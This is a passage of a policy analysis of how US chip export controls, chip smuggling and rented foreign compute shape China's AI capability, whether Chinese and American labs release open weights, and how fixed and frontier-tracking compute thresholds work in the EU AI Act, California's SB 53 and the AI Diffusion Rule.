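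The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. Nvidia put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025, and Washington has since blacklisted it. The missing chips, mostly Blackwells, may have gone to China, but the incomplete inventory doesn't prove that they did. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still looking. He added that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. The Justice Department is also investigating.

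At the same hearing, Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had obeyed the law. He had previously insisted that AI servers were too big to smuggle. In August, Taiwanese authorities had charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers, worth about $40 million, allegedly using forklifts and shipping containers.

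Enforcement has been weak for a trade of this size. The Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media. Nvidia requires buyers of its best servers to accept inspections, but it often leaves the inspections to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an interest in selling more. The trade is legal inside China, where universities and research institutes have bought restricted chips openly.

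The Commerce Department has also begun looking at the buyers. In July 2026, BIS confirmed a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese developers were getting advanced American chips, according to The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips*. The White House had earlier alleged that Moonshot used GB300 servers. BIS could put Moonshot on its restricted list, but an official said discussions of doing so were preliminary.

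Prices suggest that smugglers meet only part of the demand. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, competition would keep the price much closer to prices elsewhere. Beijing's own import limits and rising demand must also have pushed the price up.

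### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Blackwell chips could apparently rent them abroad legally. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they obtained from any other source. Much of this was in Southeast Asia, where the largest known project is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

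*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure is the total from arrangements that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted chips in China, chips whose owners do not rent them out, and chips set aside for leading American laboratories. The remainder is all the computing power that anyone could rent, so it is a ceiling on Chinese use rather than an estimate. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000.

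Demand was growing fast. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new US rule on rented computing power could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 per B300, $44 billion would buy roughly a million chips. Nvidia expects no overall loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

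Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems too pessimistic, because although a training run needs fast links between the chips in a cluster, the engineers supervising it can be in another country.

BIS now says this renting was illegal all along. In October 2023 it barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and it now reads that phrase to cover chips whose computing power goes to such an entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is scornful of the new reading, because BIS had not said so at the time and the industry had built data centres on the opposite assumption.

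### Huawei and foreign factories

By Zakaria's count, Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents of their own AI chips, more than three quarters of them designed by Huawei. A single Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, accounts for over half of the total, and it relied heavily on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown showed that TSMC in Taiwan had made the silicon that does the arithmetic, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea had made the memory. US rules bar TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, so the orders presumably went through intermediaries.

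The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies. Under the bureau's stricter November 2026 rule, chip designers with Chinese parent companies now generally need approval before a foreign factory can treat their most advanced designs as anything other than restricted data-centre chips.

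Memory is now the main constraint on Huawei's production of AI chips. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's capacity to make the processors themselves is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers (the discs from which factories cut chips) a month at the end of 2025. It estimated that a large increase in production of Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

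Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. The forecast made at the start of the year was that Huawei would supply about a quarter of China's new computing power, or 200,000 H100-equivalents. It greatly underestimated Huawei's production and greatly overestimated imports. But half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, which makes them suitable for processing users' prompts but not for training. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

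Developers who want to train on Huawei's chips have struggled to get enough of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's founder told investors, in leaked and unconfirmed remarks, that he had wanted 200,000 of the chips and received 16,000. DeepSeek had also repeatedly tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's hardware, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

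TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. The share is so high partly because legal imports collapsed, so it does not by itself show self-sufficiency.

### The total, compared with America's

Zakaria's estimates cover chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of China's total |
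|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Nick Corvino, Zakaria's colleague at ChinaTalk, worked backwards from what Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two did not compare their work until both had finished. Their agreement is reassuring, but Corvino says they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

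China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are about 14% of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% is lower mainly because it leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points, and rented ones, which would add about five. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China.

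The American advantage could be larger or much smaller, depending on policy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2025 that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. It expected that advantage to shrink sharply if the US government allowed Nvidia to sell China the B30A, a proposed cut-down Blackwell chip.

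### What each side concludes from the leaks

People who think controls are futile can point out that more than half of China's computing power came from smuggling and renting. Each restriction seems to have pushed buyers towards another source. Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS limited the H800, and when BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers reportedly sold more than $1 billion worth of other chips in about three months. As sales to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

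People who want tighter controls can use the same table to reply that the main weakness was the rules themselves, which a government can change. Of the roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents that China got from foreign suppliers, about three quarters came through legal purchases or through renting that looked legal at the time. Smuggling, the only source that plainly required breaking the rules, supplied about a quarter.

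The second argument fits the numbers better, at least up to 2025, but it proves less than its supporters would like because the reasons for the gaps in the rules remain. Nvidia wanted the sales, some officials wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips, and in November 2026 the agencies still disagreed about restricting rented computing power. Smuggling would probably also grow if the legal sources closed.

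### Proposed repairs

The largest fix so far is the BIS rule on rented computing power, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre must now check who owns that data centre's customers. If the operator refuses to say, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

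The threshold still lets a Chinese company rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s without triggering the rule. That many chips would need a little over two days to repeat the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, and about five months to repeat V3's main training run. A company might also rent just under the limit at each of several data centres, as long as the centres did not share work.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such services. The AI Overwatch Act could settle the matter, since it includes provisions on overseas data centres as well as on chip sales. The White House supplied those provisions but had not endorsed the bill by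 mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement is aimed at smuggling. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where Nvidia's processors are. This should be harder for smugglers to evade than an inspector's count. It would do nothing about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same location whoever is using it.

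Both bills and the Match Act on chipmaking tools are attached to the annual defence act, which Congress had not passed as of 4 December. Eastland reports that negotiators softened the Match Act, which would now require foreign toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning them from doing so. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it passed the Senate in May and went to the House.

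### How to tell which side is right

The rule on rented computing power targets the largest single source of China's computing power, so its effects should help show which of the two views is right. If controls cannot work, China should replace most of the lost computing power within a year or so through smuggling, new rental arrangements and Huawei's chips. If serious controls had simply not been tried, China's total computing power should fall and stay down, and its capability lag should then grow.

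If Chinese developers lost all their rented chips, the growth in their lag might be hard to detect. They would keep about 64% of their computing power. By the earlier formula, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the loss would add 2.2 months to the lag, or only one month if other sources replaced half of the lost computing power. Estimates of the lag for a single model already differ by more than that, so detecting the change would require one evaluator to run the same tests before and after the loss.

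Researchers also have to measure supply, since an unchanged lag could mean either that chips kept arriving or that developers managed without them. The first would show that controls cannot be enforced, while the second would mean that enforcement worked but mattered less than its supporters thought. Customs records, grey-market prices and Malaysia's planned requirement that data centres disclose their chip imports would help researchers estimate supply. They would also have to watch whether Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If it did, and found the electricity to run them, the chips would replace more than half of the rented computing power that the American rule targets.

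## Whether open release is a fact of the technology or a choice

Chips, methods and copied outputs determine whether a follower can build a model close to the frontier. Whether everyone else can download that model depends on the company that built it and on any government with power over the company. The lag of open-weight models therefore has two parts:

open-weight lag = time for a follower to build a comparable model + time until someone who has one publishes its weights

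Lately the delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights has been very short. Moonshot scheduled K3's weights for 27 July, 11 days after the launch, as ChinaTalk noted at the time, and it left the same interval for K3.1 Pro. But if every capable company kept its weights private, this delay would have no limit, however fast followers caught up. A lag of three to seven months before capabilities spread publicly shows that nobody has prevented that spread so far, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody could.

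### Why companies publish weights

The main motive for open release is to win users. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) that openness has let Chinese models catch up in adoption while trailing in quality, because customers get roughly 90% of the capability at a fraction of the cost and can adapt the model to their own data. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes that figure from a congressional report. OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually sensitive to price, which would raise the open-weight share, but the figure also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model privately.

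Companies can also release free models to help sell other products. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by January 2026. Alibaba rents out cloud computing, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that people who use open models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products.

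A company short of chips has another reason to publish a model's weights, because any firm with servers can then offer the model to customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI among the possible hosts. Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers after K3's launch, so publishing the weights could help it reach users it had no capacity to serve, though it might earn little from them.

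Some researchers support openness on principle. When ChinaTalk's Lily Ottinger toured Chinese laboratories, researchers told her that openness was "in our blood". They said they had learned from open-source software and wanted to give something back. A laboratory that publishes its work can presumably hire such people more easily.

Most of these motives are strongest for a company that is behind. A company that catches up can charge more for its model and has less reason to give it away. The open-weight lag could therefore grow just as Chinese developers drew level with American ones. A longer lag would mean that the public was getting frontier capabilities later, but not that nonproliferation was keeping them from a rival state.

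### Companies that changed course

Meta published its Llama models for years, then changed strategy after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025. It returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and said it would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* quotes Mark Zuckerberg objecting to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". Meta was also trailing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so open release suited its commercial position as well as its principles.

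Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing its models' weights. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 and launched three more closed models within three days in the spring of 2026, promising to keep publishing smaller ones openly. By August, Reuters was listing Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company then launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November and withheld the weights. Money may explain much of Alibaba's move toward closed models, since the company wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Beijing had proposed export controls on large models a month before the Qwen4-Max launch, but Alibaba's first closure came a year before that proposal.

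Baidu had long defended closed models, but it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1. It later launched the larger ERNIE 5.0 as a closed model. Outside China, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December.

Nothing in the technology forced these reversals. The companies responded to competitors, revenue targets and regulators, all of which can change again.

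### Beijing's policy

Xi Jinping made two proposals at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, days after K3's launch. The first was to "encourage open source development and cooperative sharing", in a translation read out by the consultancy Trivium China, and the second was to keep AI safe and under human control. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk advised caution, noting that Xi had praised openness at Davos in 2017 within weeks of an economic campaign against South Korea. His colleague Aqib Zakaria suspected that some labs wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to.

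That same month the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was discussing export controls on models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The ministry published a draft on 16 October. Companies would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold, but K3 and a few others exceed the parameter threshold.

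The draft is lenient towards publication. Under the ministry's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), open-source releases would receive licences automatically, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Selling access through an interface would not count as an export. A company could therefore face a stricter review for giving a restricted model to one foreign customer than for releasing it to the whole world. That makes sense if the aim is to protect Chinese technology while winning users, but it does little to keep a dangerous model from criminals.

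The exception is hacking. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, military or core government systems. It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model with this ability, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the controls' scope as unsettled. Companies have already become more careful. Tencent weakened the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*. Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro, but it probably began filtering the training data before the draft appeared, since it announced the model only eight days afterward.

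The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the rules a proposal on 3 December. But one part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register covered exports in advance, including licences for foreigners to use a model's weights, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week, according to a social media account linked to state television, cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Beijing has apparently not used registration to block a release, but it can now learn about some releases beforehand. In July, Zakaria had seen no system for catching a dangerous model before its weights were released.

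### Washington's policy

The US administration supports open-weight models but objects to how it believes some Chinese companies build theirs. In July, Michael Kratsios said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but called covert, industrial-scale copying unacceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened offenders with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies.

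The administration has been slow to act on such threats. A government panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but officials held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had blacklisted no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

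Support for open weights has held up since the summer. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that this support was "clear and long-standing policy", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration was also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Both measures address American dependence on China, and neither would affect a hacker who downloads K3.

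The Manhattan Institute goes further in encouraging releases. It proposes exempting American laboratories from some antitrust rules, so they can cooperate on security, if they publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests. Dario Amodei has objected that sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons. The proposed tests would address that worry only for models whose makers agree to the testing.

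### Whether one publisher is enough

A single company can put a capability in everyone's hands even if all the others hold back. If n companies can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently publishes with probability p, then

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of six companies has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of releasing its model openly, the chance that at least one does is 88%, assuming they decide independently. They do not. If five of the six are Chinese and Beijing makes one decision for all of them, only two decisions remain and the chance falls to 51%. A licensing system could therefore make open release much less likely, provided that the government running it wants to refuse permission.

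Competition, however, encourages open release. Huang objected to withholding Mythos on the grounds that people could download an equivalent, but his objection applies better to Qwen4-Max. On Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench, while K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days earlier.

Ergo gives a rough idea of how much the open-weight lag would grow if China alone closed its models. If no Chinese weights had been available on 3 December, the lag on Raschka's measure would have been at most about six months, which was Ergo's lag, instead of three. A lasting Chinese withdrawal might have a larger effect, since Amazon promoted Ergo as an alternative to Chinese models and would have had less reason to publish it without them.

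Companies can also lose control of weights they meant to restrict. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

### Permanence and safeguards

A company can later release a model it has withheld, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. A policy of withholding dangerous models therefore has to prevent the release of every one.

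However, a release is permanent only for the model released. If nobody released the weights of a better model than K3.1 Pro, the open-weight lag would grow by a month every month, from about three months now to 15 by December 2027. Defenders could use that time to fix the flaws that K3.1 Pro can find. New techniques might still improve K3.1 Pro, but defenders would know which model they faced.

Developers can try to publish a model without its dangerous abilities. Training it to refuse harmful requests is a weak protection, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo, because an attacker has to supply the missing material. Alibaba did this for Qwen4-Max, keeping data on finding and fixing flaws but dropping data meant to improve attacks. Much of the ability can survive, as K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's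 cybersecurity test showed. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that no current method can completely remove a model's risks. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### Who can run and train the largest models

A ransomware gang could afford to run a large open model such as K3. Some people find these models less worrying because they think few can afford to run them. Zakaria summarises one such argument, by Kevin Xu, that K3 needs about a dozen chips and a couple of million dollars, which Zakaria thinks any organisation or rich individual could manage. Renting is far cheaper. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights fit in the memory of 20 H100s, which would cost about $960 a day at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, and a gang could pay even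 several times that.

Cost limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run, and cloud companies could turn away suspicious customers, so governments can still use compute as a control after a release. This would help most against attacks that need thousands of copies, and least against someone who needs a few days of advice on making a pathogen.

The cost of training is a bigger obstacle, because it limits how many companies have anything dangerous to publish. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Zhipu designed its delayed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and that Alibaba said in September it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion. Chip controls could therefore slow public spread indirectly. Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing near the frontier, and it released a model every 12 months instead of every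 six, each as close to the frontier at release as before. The average open-weight lag would grow by three months, because the best public model would be six months old on average instead of three. In practice, other developers would fill some of the gap. The Business Times reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November with a quarter of GLM-5.5's parameters, and says it performs as well as models of 2 to 3 trillion.

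### Which outcomes would count

The best evidence that governments can limit public spread would be if a Chinese developer built a model clearly more dangerous than any public one and withheld its weights for a year, and nobody else published an equal in that time. A delay imposed by Beijing would be weaker evidence, but it would still help those who want time to prepare. Before the draft rules appeared, Trivium's Kendra Schaefer guessed that China might let people use a new model online at once and release the weights only after a security assessment. ChinaTalk's staff considered a scenario in which the state takes a powerful model for itself and lets the company publish only a weakened version, and three of them put the chance of this at 15%.

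If Beijing instead licensed such a model automatically, that would be evidence that nonproliferation is not feasible, at least under present policies. The technical case against feasibility would be stronger if Chinese laboratories held back and a company elsewhere still published an equivalent within months, because one country's restraint would then not be enough.

Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max shows little so far. A company that withholds a model to earn more money may release the next one if its customers leave, and a laboratory that releases nothing for a year may just lack chips. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, their progress would also be harder to measure, because outsiders such as CAISI could no longer run those models on their own servers.

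## Fixed danger thresholds and thresholds that move with the frontier

A government that wants to inspect some training runs or block the release of some weights has to specify which ones. Most rules do this with a threshold, which can stay fixed or move with the frontier.

A fixed threshold is an absolute level of compute or capability, such as 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or the ability to take over a simulated company network unaided. A frontier-tracking threshold depends on the current leading models. It might cover every training run at least a tenth as large as the largest so far, or every model stronger than the best open-weight one.

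A fixed capability threshold guards against a known danger. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it matters little how many better models exist. A threshold that moves with the frontier guards against dangers that nobody has identified yet. Pilz and colleagues expect these dangers to appear first in the models of the largest spenders, so testing those few models should give the earliest warning. Regulators can estimate a model's compute before training but can test its capabilities only afterwards, so a fixed compute threshold is usually meant to approximate a fixed capability, though the approximation gets worse as methods improve.

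### How long a capability stays above the line

Suppose a capability first appears in the largest training run to date, which takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and better methods then cut the compute needed for it threefold a year. Under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, developers can build a model with that capability without triggering the rule after

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

Now suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. The threshold again starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it rises while the cost of the capability falls. They meet at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after

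log(10) / log(3 × 4) ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months

| Yearly gain from methods | Months above a fixed threshold | Months above a threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 25 | 11 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 9 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 7 |

In the earlier worked example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute also needed eleven months to catch up. The two periods match because such a follower's largest run is exactly a tenth of the leader's. The moving threshold therefore stops covering the capability just as that follower reaches it. A follower with slightly less compute never triggers the rule, even if copying lets it catch up in half the time.

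DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below both thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run on record at the end of 2024 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

It is harder to tell which thresholds Kimi K3 crossed. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3, training K3 took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the fixed threshold. Two public models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2025. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year from then on, a tenth of that compute would have been nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by K3's launch. Moonshot would have needed more than six times V3's tokens to reach that level.

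### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines a moving definition with a fixed compute threshold. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as matching or exceeding those of "the most advanced" models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

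The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", but the Act gives reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think the definition refers to whichever models are most advanced at the time, so the threshold should rise with the frontier. But the article also mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. If the Commission had started from 10²⁵ in August 2024, when the Act came into force, and kept pace with a frontier that grows fourfold a year, the threshold would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁶ by December 2026. Adjusting instead for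 a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would have lowered it to about 8 × 10²³, less than 1/300 of that figure.

The article also mentions more efficient hardware, but Heim and Koessler suspect that including it was a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP any more dangerous.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a detailed safety framework. The compute threshold does not move automatically, but from January 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update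 the definitions.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was still about a thousand times the compute used to train an early version of AlphaFold. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit such models, because their abilities depend more on data quality and many groups can afford to train them.

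ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right, SB 53's definition misses both K3 and GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that wrote working attacks on Firefox.

### The diffusion rule's link to open weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded, contained the first American export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except to trusted countries and companies. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) both describe an exemption for open-weight models that also covered any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even one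 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The exemption makes sense if the aim is to preserve a lead, because denying a foreign laboratory a model achieves little when it can download a better one. It also means that controls on a closed model last only until open-weight models catch up. If the rule had still been in force on 3 December 2026, and officials had measured power by the index that Raschka used, nearly every closed model more than about three months old would have been exempt from controls because of K3.1 Pro.

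A Chinese company could therefore have lifted American export controls by publishing a model. The choice of index would also have mattered, because K3 was further behind at hacking than on general benchmarks. A rule based on a general index could have lifted controls on a closed model that was much better at hacking than any model people could download.

Foreign developers could also free their own models from the controls by publishing their weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that the rule did not restrict this. But CSIS noted that a developer renting chips could not prove before training that it would publish the weights afterwards, so a cautious cloud company might refuse its business.

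The rule's chip limits also used both kinds of threshold. Each country in the middle tier had a fixed cap on imports, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Approved companies from that tier had a cap that rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. BIS meant this cap to stay one generation behind the frontier. But it rose only 3.2-fold in two years, while training runs that grow fourfold a year would grow 16-fold, so the companies would probably have fallen much further behind than BIS intended.

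### How many models each kind covers

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by 2028. They assumed that AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest used about 90% of training compute.

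| Models covered, median forecast (90% range) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new each year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, so comparing them directly with the third exaggerates the difference. In the median forecast, about 22 new models pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. A regulator's workload would therefore roughly double in three years under the EU's threshold but stay about the same under the moving threshold.

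The count under the moving threshold stays steady largely because of the forecast's assumptions. If developers always divide compute in the same proportions relative to the largest run, the number of models near it cannot change much, however fast total compute grows. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether more companies will get close to the frontier. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the check.

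Their totals are also more likely to be too low than too high, because their dataset leaves out many less prominent models. And they count models worldwide, whereas the EU can regulate only those offered there.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, who ran a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that no government has explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that the laws define FLOP too loosely to prevent evasion.

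Her most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outscored Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This comparison exaggerates her point, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Llama took about a fifth of the compute, not a twentieth. That gap is still large enough for a compute threshold to cover the weaker model but not the better one.

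Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index of several risk measures instead of compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends much the same to policymakers. Cohere sells models, so it has an interest in which ones regulators cover. A percentile threshold would require a careful definition of what counts as a model. If developers release 200 models a year, the top 5% is ten models, but it could be hundreds if thousands of minor variants also count.

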